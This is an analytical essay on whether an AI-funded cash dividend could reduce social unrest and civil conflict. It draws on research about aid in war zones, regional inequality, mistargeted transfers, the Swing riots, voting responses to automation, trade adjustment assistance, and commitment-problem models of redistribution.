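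Other payments may not lose support after eight months, because the $75 came only once and recipients knew it would not come again. A monthly dividend would give people regular evidence that the government kept its word, but a late or reduced payment would be evidence that it hadn't, and the Kandahar recipients became angrier at the government and had more disputes with the police and local leaders.

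### Loyalty or independence?

According to Lyall and colleagues, the evidence that government transfers win public support outside war zones is mixed. We would expect this if the money makes recipients like the government more but also makes them need its favour less.

A clerk who earns 10 from an employer with ties to the ruling party might want to campaign for the opposition but face a 50 percent chance of being found out and fired. If the clerk's utility is the square root of income, as the labourer's was, campaigning lowers the clerk's expected utility by half the difference between utility with the job and without it.

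| | Expected cost of campaigning |
|---|---|
| No dividend | $0.5(\sqrt{10} - 0) = 1.58$ |
| Dividend of 20 that nobody can take away | $0.5(\sqrt{30} - \sqrt{20}) = 0.50$ |
| Dividend of 20, lost along with the job | $0.5(\sqrt{30} - 0) = 2.74$ |

If campaigning is worth 1 to the clerk, it is worthwhile with a secure dividend but much too risky if the party can cut the dividend off. The insurance that made rebellion less frightening for the labourer also makes peaceful opposition less frightening. Two governments could therefore make equal payments and get opposite results, depending on whether recipients think they could lose the money over their politics. However, some clerks will be grateful to the party for the money and no longer want to campaign against it.

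Campaigning for the opposition does not threaten peace. A secure dividend could lead to more strikes, marches and election defeats for the government, yet still make the country less violent, because people could pursue their grievances without risking destitution. A ruler who wanted only to stay in office would consider that dividend a failure and prefer one that punished dissent. If a dividend did punish dissent, the absence of protest would be weak evidence that people were content.

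### Who gets the credit for an AI dividend?

People can be grateful only to someone they believe is responsible, and they could credit several parties for an AI dividend. The companies would earn the profits, a legislature would pass the law, a president might announce the payments, and an agency would send them out.

A government can get credit for a programme that someone else paid for. Lyall and colleagues cite research in Bangladesh, where people became more confident in their local government after learning that the United States had funded a project. They suggest that politicians look competent when they bring in outside money. A president could similarly gain more from making AI companies pay than from spending ordinary tax revenue. The short-lived shift in Kandahar also suggests that a government could abuse this effect by making a single payment shortly before an election. The payment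 might win votes even if the support faded eight months later, when the government no longer needed it.

If AI companies paid people directly, through their own apps and under their own names, the companies might get the credit instead of the government. They could then warn recipients that a proposed tax or safety rule would reduce next month's payment. Officials would find it harder to regulate a company that millions of people regarded as the source of their income.

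Politicians could claim less credit for payments that an independent fund made to everyone by formula. People might come to see the money as theirs by right, as they do a pension they have paid into, and feel little gratitude or loyalty to the government for it.

The information model suggests a trade-off between loyalty to the government and calm about elections. In the model, villagers help the government because they will lose their services if it loses control. Citizens would have a similar reason to defend a government if its rivals threatened to abolish their dividend. If every serious party promised to keep paying and people believed it, the dividend would give citizens no reason to prefer the current government, but they would also have less reason to panic when that government lost an election.

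## Resentment between those who are paid and those who are not

A payment can win over the people who receive it and anger those who don't, even if they are not in hardship. A household with enough to eat may resent a neighbour's cheque, and a prosperous region may resent paying for a poor one.

### Poverty, disappointment and gaps between groups

Absolute poverty means having too little for basics such as food and shelter, regardless of what others have. Relative deprivation is the gap between what people have and what they think they should have. In 1970 the political scientist Ted Gurr argued that this gap leads to violence. A graduate who expected a legal career and ends up living on an AI dividend could be relatively deprived without being poor. Horizontal inequality, the gap between groups, can involve political power and status as well as income.

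Researchers looking for a link between inequality and civil war long relied on the Gini coefficient, but two influential studies from 2003 and 2004 found that it did not help predict where wars began. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) argues that those studies measured the wrong kind of inequality. Suppose half of a country's people earn 20 and the other half earn 80. The Gini coefficient is 0.3 whether the two groups live side by side everywhere or in separate regions, but in the second case people in one region earn a quarter as much as people in the other.

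Critics of Gurr's theory objected that every society contains frustrated people, so frustration can't explain why only some societies have wars. Cederman and colleagues reply that groups can turn frustration into action. Members compare themselves with another group, decide the gap is unjust, and already have social networks through which to organise. A country's poor, by contrast, are often scattered and may have no organisation in common.

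"Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War" combined a map of ethnic groups' settlement areas with a map of economic output to estimate each group's income per person. In highly unequal countries, both richer and poorer groups fought civil wars more often than groups close to the national average. Exclusion from government also raised the risk, and a cash payment does not end that exclusion.

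The result for richer groups suggests that a government that redistributes wealth to ease one region's grievance may create a new one in another. Cederman and colleagues cite Slovenia and Croatia, the most prosperous parts of Yugoslavia, which broke away. They also quote Donald Horowitz, a scholar of ethnic conflict, who observed that people in advantaged regions often believe they are subsidising poorer ones.

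The evidence has weaknesses. The output map covers only 1990, and in countries such as Myanmar poor official statistics hide most of the differences between groups. The method also can't separate the incomes of two groups living in the same city. Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann (2015) acknowledge in *Triangulating horizontal inequality* that the link between group inequality and war remains controversial.

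The finding is also about ethnic civil war. Nicholas Sambanis, whom the 2011 paper quotes, thinks that inequality between individuals may still matter for popular revolutions and class conflict. AI would mainly divide owners from workers, which is a class division, so the Gini coefficient's poor record in predicting civil wars is not very reassuring.

### Less inequality, but a wider regional gap

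The same payment can reduce inequality between individuals and increase it between regions. In a hypothetical country with two regions of equal population, the North has both the AI companies and the people they have put out of work, so half of its residents earn 90 and half earn 10. Everyone in the South earns 40. The government could tax everyone except the poorest group at 10 percent and give that group the proceeds, or it could tax everyone at 10 percent and pay everyone the same amount.

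| | Poor northerners | Rich northerners | Southerners | Gini | North's average | South's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 10 | 90 | 40 | 0.333 | 50 | 40 |
| Payments to the poorest | 27 | 81 | 36 | 0.225 | 54 | 36 |
| Equal payments to everyone | 13.5 | 85.5 | 40.5 | 0.300 | 49.5 | 40.5 |

Paying the poorest cuts the Gini coefficient by a third. It also raises the North's average income from 25 percent above the South's to 50 percent above. Each payment is easy to defend, since it goes to the people who have least. But a southern politician could truthfully complain that the poorer region is subsidising the richer one, and if southerners belonged to a different ethnic group, that complaint could be dangerous.

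The equal payment shrinks every gap by 10 percent, including the gap between the regions, but the poorest northerners gain only 3.5 instead of 17.

### Paying the wrong households

Even a fairly accurate test of need produces a lot of mistakes. Suppose 30 of a village's 100 households are poor, and officials classify 80 percent of the poor and 80 percent of the rest correctly. They will pay 24 poor households, miss six, and pay 14 that aren't poor. More than a third of the recipients won't qualify, and their neighbours will probably know which ones.

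When a cash transfer programme in Indonesia paid the wrong people, the mistakes seem to have increased crime within communities and reduced participation in community groups (Cameron and Shah, 2014, *Can Mistargeting Destroy Social Capital and Stimulate Crime?*). Cameron and Shah attribute this harm to the misallocation, so it is not evidence that cash is divisive when it reaches the right people.

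Paying people who don't need the money may do more harm than failing to pay people who do. Kosec and Mo (2025), in *The unintended consequences of social transfer programs*, reviewed nearly 90 studies of how transfers affect politics and social life. In an article about the review, *Anti-poverty programs can change how people see the state and each other*, they report that transfers can increase crime or conflict when benefits leak to better-off households. A poor family that misses out might blame a small budget or a clerical error, but those explanations are harder to believe when the village head's cousin has been paid.

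Anger about who receives payments can become political. The Devpolicy Blog describes Indonesian media reports of jealousy, community tensions and protests over the unfair distribution of cash transfers. A payment reserved for people who had lost work to AI would be even harder to target, because officials would have to establish why someone lost a job as well as how little they earn.

### Disputes over village grants

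Another Indonesian programme, the Kecamatan Development Program (KDP), caused many arguments, but few turned violent. It gave each subdistrict a fixed grant, and the villages in that subdistrict competed for shares by proposing roads, bridges or water pipes. By 2006 it had spent over $1 billion and reached more than 28,000 villages, according to *Indonesian Social Development* (2006).

*Local Conflict and Development Projects in Indonesia* (Barron, Diprose and Woolcock, 2007) found that development projects often start disputes. Villages and factions compete for the money, and people who don't know how a decision was made tend to think it was unfair. Projects can also reopen old quarrels. However, disputes over a project were much less likely to become violent if it had clear procedures for handling them. It found that the procedures that mattered in the Kecamatan Development Program (KDP)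 included public forums, facilitators and ways to make a complaint.

The procedures helped less with conflicts unrelated to the project. People rarely brought such conflicts to KDP, although those they did bring were usually resolved. Relations between social groups improved under the programme, but Barron and colleagues' policy brief, *CDD and local conflict*, reports mixed evidence that it made villagers better at resolving conflict.

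A complaints procedure also needs someone whom both sides trust. McLaughlin and Perdana's *Conflict and Dispute Resolution in Indonesia* analysed a 2006 survey of 12,862 Indonesian households. Villagers most often used the village head to settle disputes, but those who thought the head was corrupt were less likely to report this. Households were also more likely to report conflict where there was a development project. That fits the finding that projects start disputes, but the survey didn't count incidents or record their severity, and people who know more about village affairs may simply report more.

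More recent research suggests that competition for grants can reduce conflict. *Can Competition Between Villages Reduce Conflict Within Them?* (2026) summarises a study of Indonesia's Kecamatan Development Program (KDP) by Teevrat Garg and three co-authors. Each subdistrict's grant stayed the same however many villages had to share it, so more villages meant more competition. Under KDP, a subdistrict with 11 villages had on average 11 percent fewer conflicts than a comparable one with 10. The reduction was in violence within villages, and there was no sign of more violence between them.

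Villages that bid and lost benefited almost as much as those that won, while villages that never bid saw no significant change. Attendance at village meetings was also higher where competition was stronger. Garg and colleagues suggest that preparing a bid gave neighbours a reason to cooperate, or made them think of themselves more as villagers and less as members of an ethnic or religious group. When there were too many competitors, some villages stopped bidding and the benefit disappeared.

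This doesn't contradict Barron and colleagues, because a contest can cause arguments and still reduce violence. It also suggests that the way people lose matters. Neighbours share the loss when their village's bid fails, but a household that a targeting committee rejects loses alone and may live next door to one that was accepted.

### Cash in wartime Ethiopia

Ethiopia's federal government fought the regional government of Tigray from 2020 to 2022, and both sides mobilised supporters along ethnic lines. *Armed Conflict, Community-based Cash Transfers, and Social Cohesion* (Nigus, Abay and Tabe-Ojong, 2025) tests whether cash could help people in six regions rebuild their social lives while fighting continued in parts of the country.

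Researchers randomly divided 180 communities into four groups. In three groups, committees of local leaders each received either 10,000 or 20,000 birr (about $180 or $360) to share among roughly 20 households. Some committees had to follow set rules about need, while others chose their own. In the fourth group, committees did the same with imaginary money. This let the researchers compare households that missed out while their neighbours were paid with households that would have missed out had the money been real.

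Households with more fighting nearby took less part in community life. Ten more battles within 15 kilometres were associated with a fall of 0.22 standard deviations in an index of social interaction and 0.40 in an index of active membership in local associations. In communities that received cash, these losses almost entirely disappeared. The results did not clearly differ by whether leaders followed set rules or by how much money they had.

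Excluded households did not clearly withdraw from community life when their neighbours received cash. This is encouraging but a weak test of resentment, because the committees judged about four-fifths of households eligible. That made the targeted payment nearly universal, which may be why it caused so little trouble.

Households outside their community's largest ethnic group lost more social ties and recovered more of them with cash. The difference from households in the largest group is only borderline significant. Households outside the largest group also supplied about 60 percent of the observations, a surprisingly high share that would require very mixed communities.

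The result for social interaction may also just reflect communities catching up. In 2019, before any payments, the communities that would later get cash scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower than the others, and Nigus and colleagues estimate that cash raised social interaction by 0.21 even where there was no fighting. The result for associations is more convincing because the groups started out similar on that measure. Neither index measures violence. Fighting also kept the researchers from returning to 84 of the original 264 communities, so some of the places with the worst conflict are probably missing.

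### Why similar programmes have opposite effects

Kosec and Mo looked for patterns that could explain why transfers bring some communities together and divide others. Trust and social cohesion improved more among women, unskilled workers and the very poor, who may value being recognised as well as being paid. But resentment grew when people who missed out thought they were just as needy or that the recipients didn't deserve help. This resentment was strongest in places with many displaced people, high inequality or deep social divisions.

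Late payments and selection that looks arbitrary or political can also undermine trust in the state, while punctual payments under clear rules tend to build it. Kosec and Mo found that programmes covering more of the population caused less resentment than narrowly targeted ones, and that complaints procedures and community dialogue strengthened the programmes' benefits.

This fits the Indonesian and Ethiopian cases well, but the explanations are hard to test separately. A competent government is likely to have clear rules, pay on time and handle complaints, so comparing countries can't easily show which of these keeps people content. Some of the advice may also backfire in a war. Kosec and Mo recommend making the government's role visible so that people know whom to credit, but in the Philippines, rebels may have targeted the village grants because they were visible.

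### Would paying everyone help?

If everyone qualifies, nobody can complain that officials put the wrong household on the list, that someone cheated a poverty test, or that a rich neighbour received money meant for the poor. Kosec and Mo's finding about broad coverage supports this, but covering most poor households is different from covering a whole nation. The evidence from Indonesia and Ethiopia also concerns targeted payments.

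A universal payment also shifts part of the argument from who receives the money to who pays for it. In the two-region example, a targeted payment raised the poorest northerners' income by 17 with a tax of 10 percent. Equal payments would require a tax of about 49 percent to do the same. Most southerners shouldn't mind, because they would each pay about 19 and get 22 back. Rich northerners would pay about 44 and get the same 22, so they would lose roughly 22 instead of the 9 they lost under the targeted programme. If the people who lost most were concentrated in one region or ethnic group, their leaders could present the dividend as money taken from their people. This could happen with an AI dividend if most of the companies and shareholders who funded it were in a few cities.

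The government also has to define "everyone". It could include only citizens, or also long-term residents, refugees, children and people living abroad. Suppose a fund pays out $1,000 a year to 100 people, so each gets $10. If ten newcomers qualify, the payment falls to about $9.09, which gives existing recipients a financial reason to keep others out. Today a newcomer who finds a job pays taxes and may add more to the public budget than they take. If AI does most of the work, newcomers may contribute little in taxes, and the argument over who should qualify could get worse.

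Kosec and Mo found that transfers can increase conflict when people believe the transfers help outsiders. But Nigus and colleagues cite studies in which cash transfers improved relations between refugees and their hosts. Limiting the dividend to citizens would avoid some resentment among citizens but create it among noncitizens who had lived and worked in the country for years. People in countries without their own AI companies might object whether or not those noncitizens were paid.

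Equal payments can also seem unfair when people's losses are unequal. Suppose each person in one region loses 20 because of AI, and people in another region lose nothing. A dividend of 10 for everyone, funded from elsewhere, leaves people in the first region 10 worse off than before and people in the second 10 better off, so the gap between them is still 20. If the people who lost most are spread across the country, the result may be a lot of private disappointment. If they belong mainly to one region or ethnic group, equal payments could leave the kind of inequality that Cederman and colleagues connect with civil war.

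The government could pay more to people who had lost more, but then it would need a list of who qualified, and people would fight over who was on it. One compromise is an equal payment for everyone, plus a smaller, separate fund for people or places with unusually large losses. Mistakes in the smaller fund would not put anyone's basic payment at risk. The experience of Indonesia's Kecamatan Development Program (KDP) suggests setting up public hearings and a complaints procedure before the first claims arrive.

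## Whether money makes up for lost work

Few people who lose work to AI in a peaceful country will have a rebel army to join. They are more likely to march, damage the machines, or vote for a party that promises to overturn the existing order. Voting for a radical party is lawful and nonviolent, but it is some sign of how angry people are, and researchers can measure it where riots are rare.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

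English farm labourers in the early nineteenth century spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain out of its husks by hand. This work could provide up to half of their income for the season. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and by 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

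Nobody kept a register of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth (2020) compiled one for *Rage against the Machines*. They searched nearly 119,000 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a machine, usually because a farm was for sale or a manufacturer was listing its customers, and added machines from official farming surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a known machine and 13.6 percent of other parishes.

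That comparison could mislead if farmers avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers grew less often on heavy clay, so parishes with lighter soil tended to have more machines. Those parishes had been no more prone to unrest than others before 1830, but they had more riots once the Swing movement began.

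This is good evidence that the machines caused unrest, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The soil method implies about 6.5 extra riots for each advertised machine. With roughly 600 of these machines in the data, that would make 3,900 riots, more than actually took place. The advertisements missed most machines, since only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a machine had any advertised. If there were about nine machines for each one advertised, each machine caused about 0.7 riots. But the total would still be too high, so the true effect is probably towards the lower end of the margin of error.

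Other work seems to have made machines less likely to lead to riots. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half, perhaps because labourers there could leave for a factory job. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, which left families without grazing for a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these two results suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups of parishes. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth said that someone will always try to start unrest, so the question is why conditions allowed it to spread.

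The factory towns are a discouraging precedent for transformative AI, which could do the factory jobs as well.

### Did poor relief calm the countryside?

England already had a welfare system in 1830. Under the Poor Laws, parishes taxed local property to support people who could not support themselves. In the parishes with records, relief came to about 14 shillings per resident in 1803. This relief didn't prevent the riots, but there might have been more of them without it.

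Caprettini and Voth did not test this. They had figures on relief for only 1,251 of their 9,674 parishes, and these were nearly 30 years old when the riots started. Even better records might not show the effect of relief. The parishes with the most labourers out of work probably spent the most on it, so relief could appear to cause riots, just as aid can appear to cause violence when donors send it to war zones.

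People also rioted over poor relief. Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019) quotes an earlier summary by Caprettini and Voth, in which labourers burned down farmhouses and drove out the overseers of the poor. Overseers decided who got relief and how much. An equal AI dividend would not need anyone to make those decisions, so it might provoke less of this anger.

### Robots and radical votes

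Hardly any farm labourers could vote in 1830, but workers who lose out to machines today usually can, and some seem to vote for radical candidates.

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared 3,108 American counties. They used each area's mix of industries to estimate how much its exposure to industrial robots had grown, then checked whether the Republican vote share rose more in exposed areas between 2012 and 2016. A county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure swung towards Donald Trump by about 1.3 percentage points more than one at the 25th. Allowing for demographics, manufacturing, Chinese imports and differences between states cuts the gap to about 0.4 points. Frey and colleagues prefer an estimate of about 0.9 points, which uses each area's industries in 1980 to avoid confusing the effect of robots with recent local shocks.

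The preferred estimate implies that Trump would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if exposure to robots had barely grown before the election. The three states were very close, so even a small effect could have changed the result. By the same estimate, robots account for only about 1.1 points of the 5.9-point rise in the Republican share in the average county. The results are also for counties rather than individual voters, so a county with many robots could have swung to Trump because shopkeepers and pensioners changed their votes, even if the displaced workers did not.

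*We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) uses a more individual measure of exposure to robots to study elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. It uses each survey respondent's age, sex, education and region to predict what kind of job they would have had before the latest wave of robots, then combines this with how easily a machine could do that job and how quickly the country was adopting robots. The measure therefore covers people who never got a factory job as well as those who lost one. This makes it useful for thinking about AI, since firms may stop hiring long before they lay off workers.

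People with greater exposure to robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. Bocconi University, where Anelli and colleagues work, reports that support was 3.5 percentage points higher among people at the 75th percentile of exposure than among those at the 25th. Average support for these parties in the data was only about 5 percent. Robots may not explain the whole gap, because the exposure measure partly reflects education, sex and region, and less-educated men in industrial regions may favor the radical right for other reasons.

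The choice of party is puzzling. Anelli and colleagues cite two studies in which workers in jobs at risk of automation wanted the government to do more to reduce inequality. Left-wing parties offered this, yet they gained no votes from automation, and the mainstream left may even have lost some. Anelli and colleagues suggest that voters stopped believing promises of compensation, especially after the financial crisis strained public budgets. They also point to the decline of trade unions, which once tied factory workers to the left. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig says the team is collecting union membership data to test that idea.

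People who lose their jobs may want a dividend and still vote for someone who promises to bring back the work, so a poll in favour of redistribution is not evidence that a dividend will win them over.

### Paying workers who lose out to trade

For 60 years, the United States tried to compensate workers who had lost their jobs to imports through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program Congress created in 1962 at President Kennedy's urging. Together with unemployment insurance, it replaced up to 75 percent of a worker's previous wage for a year.

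*Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) describes how the programme rarely lived up to this. In its first six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received. Congress later loosened the rules, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent over the next two years. The programme lapsed in 2022.

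When the aid did reach people, it may have reduced the political backlash. In *Costly Jobs*, Margalit (2011) found that local job losses from foreign competition reduced the president's share of the vote more than other local job losses did, but that between 2000 and 2004 the effect was smaller where the government had certified more of the affected workers for training and income support. *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* reports that counties with a history of successful applications for aid also lobbied less for protection from imports.

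Both results could have another explanation, because places that are good at getting aid may differ politically from places that aren't. Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, largely avoided this problem by studying delays in processing applications. The Labor Department assigned applications to investigators mainly by workload, without regard to location. Some investigators were habitually slow, and whether a town got one of them was mostly a matter of chance.

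In the quarter of counties with the strongest unions, an extra delay of about 100 days in deciding an application raised the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote by about 3 percentage points. In surveys, delays made union members more likely to disapprove of the president but had no clear effect on other people, probably because unions spread news of the delays. The electoral effect was about the same whether officials eventually approved or rejected the application.

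Three points is a surprisingly large swing. In its busiest year after 1980, the programme certified only about 280,000 workers nationwide, so anger would have had to spread well beyond the applicants to produce it. Investigators also weren't assigned entirely at random, because their experience with an industry counted too. Still, long delays were common. The law allowed 40 days for a decision, but the average in 2009 was 153. A fund that makes people prove AI took their jobs could easily develop the same delays.

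### Is it the income or the standing?

Many people doubt that any amount of money can replace a job, because work also gives people social standing, a sense of purpose and some control over their lives. If they are right, a generous dividend could meet displaced workers' material needs and still leave them angry.

The reply is that the jobs people mourn were mostly well paid. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* reports that in 2000, 43 percent of American manufacturing workers without a four-year degree were in the top third of earners, compared with 23 percent of similar workers in other industries. Someone who goes from a car plant to a fast-food counter loses a lot of income as well as a respected trade, and the lost income alone might explain the anger.

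Most of the evidence fits either view.

| Finding | If income matters most | If standing, purpose or control matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines led to fewer riots near factory towns | Labourers could earn a wage there | They could also find a new trade |
| Voters reacted more to jobs lost to foreign competition | Those jobs may have been harder to replace | Losing out to a foreign rival feels like a betrayal |
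| Aid for workers hurt by imports softened the backlash | It replaced some of their wages | The government had acknowledged the harm |
| Robots raised support for the radical right even after researchers allowed for fears about status | Exposed people had worse job prospects | Surveys may capture fears about status poorly |
| Tariffs won votes without raising incomes | Voters may have expected gains later | A politician was taking their side |

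The best evidence for the income view comes from *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, by Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021). They found that the effect of robots remained after they controlled for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and the feeling that one's status was under threat. If lost status fully explained the effect, it should have mostly disappeared. However, their earlier paper found that exposure to robots made people feel less able to influence politics, and a monthly payment might not change that.

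The political effects of tariffs are harder to explain by income. Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Help for the Heartland?*, studied the tariffs Trump imposed in 2018 and 2019, mainly on Chinese goods. By 2023 the tariffs had not raised employment or earnings in the areas they were supposed to protect, but people there had become more likely to call themselves Republicans and to vote for Trump in 2020 and 2024. These gains were largest in the places that Chinese competition had hit hardest in the 2000s, although employment there did no better than elsewhere.

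Residents did not think their own incomes had improved, so they hadn't simply misjudged the results. Autor and colleagues think residents were rewarding Trump for confronting China. Some may still have been hoping for jobs, though by 2024 they had been waiting six years. This is a problem for supporters of a dividend, because it suggests that a policy can win over people who lost work even if it pays them nothing. A policy that does pay them might fail to win them over if they see it as giving up on their jobs.

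Baccini and Weymouth (2019), in *Gone For Good*, also favor the status explanation. They treat the loss of factory jobs as a threat to the social position of white Americans in particular, and found that voters punished incumbents more for layoffs of white workers. If white workers were losing better-paid jobs, though, lost income could explain at least part of that difference.

A cleaner test would replace all the income of people who had lost their jobs, without giving them new jobs. Poor relief in 1830 paid little, and Trade Adjustment Assistance usually came with training for another job.

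### A thousand dollars a month

Guaranteed-income trials test the effect of money more directly, though not on people who have lost work to machines. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* describes the trial most relevant to politics, which took place in the United States. Non-profit organisations gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Researchers assigned people to the groups at random, then followed them through surveys, interviews and voting records.

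The extra money had almost no effect on recipients' politics. They were no more likely to vote, and their party loyalties, opinions on policy, trust in institutions and support for democracy barely moved. A trial with too few people can miss an effect, but *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, the paper on these results, rules out an effect on turnout as large as the usual gap between richer and poorer Americans.

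There were a few small exceptions. Recipients felt slightly warmer towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments. They also rated their own and other racial groups about 2 points higher on a 100-point scale. The researchers suspect that recipients were in a better mood. There was also some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, and as a reasonable condition for government benefits. That should ease fears that free money makes people stop valuing work, but it also suggests that people who lost their jobs might still miss working even if they received payments.

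The trial gives little reason to expect that cash will make people either more radical or less. It is weak evidence about unrest, because the researchers measured attitudes and voting, and low-income Americans rarely riot in any given three years. The payments also differed from an AI dividend in ways that could matter a great deal:

- The money came from charities. Nobody could thank the government for it or blame the government when it stopped.
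- Recipients knew it would end after three years, so they had no reason to organise to defend it.
- They had not, as a group, just lost careers to a machine. For most of them the payment was an addition, not a poor substitute for a salary.
- Payments to a thousand people can't change a country's politics. A national dividend would give parties something to campaign on and taxpayers something to resent.

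Some effects may also take longer than three years to appear. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* followed two generations of American households that received unconditional payments. The parents voted no more than before, but children from poorer homes were more likely to vote when they grew up.

### The backlash against AI in 2026

In March 2026, Leibenluft described research on how many jobs AI might displace as inconclusive and sometimes contradictory, but opposition has already formed.

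In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne describes growing resistance to data centres across the United States. Both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, have called for a halt to new ones. Byrne compares the mood with that of the London millers whom many people suspected of burning down the city's first steam-powered mill. But the American resistance he describes works through politicians and building approvals rather than arson.

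He also cites a May 2026 poll by King's College London, in which 69 percent of the British public were worried about the economic effects of AI-related job losses. Most of this worry must be about future losses, since Byrne reports that only a quarter of British businesses, and 44 percent of those with more than 250 employees, were using AI in late 2025.

People may therefore act before they lose anything. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives. His argument is theoretical, with historical analogies instead of measurements. But if he is right, a dividend that begins only when AI profits are large enough to fund it could come too late to prevent the first wave of unrest.

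### Which complaints could a dividend answer?

A dividend most directly addresses the complaint about fairness. In the King's College poll, 65 percent of the public thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7 percent expected everyone to share them fairly. A regular payment would give people some evidence to the contrary. Byrne uses the poll to argue for a public AI fund, so he has a reason to emphasise the complaints that money can fix.

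Whether a dividend would ease the fear of losing a job depends on its size. A payment of $1,000 a month replaces 40 percent of a $30,000 wage but only 15 percent of an $80,000 salary. To match the 75 percent that Trade Adjustment Assistance offered in 1962, a dividend would have to pay the higher earner $60,000 a year, and an equal dividend would have to pay everyone else that much too. Temporary top-ups based on people's previous wages would cost far less, but officials would have to decide quickly who qualified.

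Money does much less to address distrust. Byrne quotes the American think tank Third Way, which concluded that opposition to data centres stems less from AI itself than from anger at large corporations and the government. Payments to people who distrust both would come from one or the other.

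## Promises of redistribution that can be withdrawn

People who distrust the government have a practical reason to doubt an AI dividend, because the government can later stop the payments. This matters most to groups that give something up in return, such as a union that calls off a strike against automation. Once the machines are running, the union may have no way to make the government keep paying.

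### Why people turn down bargains that would suit both sides

Political scientists have studied this kind of commitment problem most closely in wars. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why countries fight when war is so destructive. Suppose two equally strong countries want territory worth 100, and fighting over it would destroy 20 of that value. Each can expect to get 40 from a war, so both would be better off splitting the territory equally and getting 50 each.

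Countries may fail to reach such a deal because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, which makes it hard to agree on terms. Fearon argued that they can also fail when neither is bluffing. If one country would gain by breaking the deal later, and nobody can force it to comply, the other may prefer to fight now.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that bluffing is a poor explanation for long wars, because the sides learn each other's strength as they fight. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Powell traced several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. A side that is strong now but expects to weaken can secure a gain by fighting at once. Its opponent could promise it as much in future payments, but would have little reason to pay once power had shifted. The Philippine town that could pay its local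 rebels only after a project had succeeded was in the same position as that opponent.

Courts enforce most promises within a country. A government's promise to redistribute wealth is harder to enforce because the government can change the law.

### Why rulers might extend the vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used this idea to explain why rich elites have sometimes given poorer people the vote. In their model, which Powell (2004) reviews alongside models of war, the poor can threaten a revolution only occasionally, such as when a recession has weakened the state. The elite can calm them by handing over money, but everyone knows the elite will have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed.

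Suppose the elite can afford to pay at most 10 a year. It pays 10 now, and in each later year it pays only if the public can again threaten to revolt, which happens with probability $q$. People value a payment next year at 0.9 times the same payment today, a number that economists call the discount factor. The promise is then worth

$$10 + 10q\,(0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = 10(1 + 9q)$$

If the public can threaten revolt every year, $q$ is 1 and the promise is worth 100. If it can do so half the time, the promise is worth 55, and if it can do so one year in ten, 19. Suppose a revolt is worth 50 to the public, allowing for the chance that it fails. The promise then prevents a revolt in the first two cases but not in the third.

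An elite whose promise is worth only 19 can give people the vote instead. Voters then set the payments, in quiet years as well as dangerous ones. If they choose 6 a year, the vote is worth 60 to them, which is enough to prevent a revolt even though 6 is less than the 10 the elite had been offering. The elite has to pay every year, but it avoids losing everything in a revolt.

People who can revolt at any time may be less likely to gain the right to vote, because a promise of money is enough to satisfy them.

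The elite may later try to take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson also modelled coups, in which voters are the ones who cannot make a binding promise. Voters could promise to keep taxes low if the rich do not back a coup, but they can raise taxes again once the threat has passed.

In the model, the public acts as one person. But each individual would rather stay at home while others take the risks, so a revolt may not happen even if it would benefit most people. Fear of revolution is also only one explanation for extending the vote, since politicians sometimes do so because they expect the new voters to support them.

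### If AI does the work and the fighting

Ordinary people can threaten a government largely because it needs them. A general strike shuts down the economy, and a ruler can't put down a revolt if the soldiers refuse to shoot. Strikes would do less damage if AI could do most jobs, and a ruler with automated weapons would depend less on soldiers' obedience, so $q$ in the example would fall.

A revolt might also become less likely to succeed. If automated weapons cut the public's chance of winning a prize worth 100 from 50 percent to 10 percent, the expected value of a revolt would fall from 50 to 10.

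| | How often the public can threaten revolt | Most that the promise can be worth | Value of revolt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Half of all years | 55 | 50 | Payments keep the peace |
| AI replaces workers but not soldiers | One year in ten | 19 | 50 | Revolt |
| AI replaces workers and soldiers | One year in ten | 19 | 10 | Quiet, with small and rare payments |

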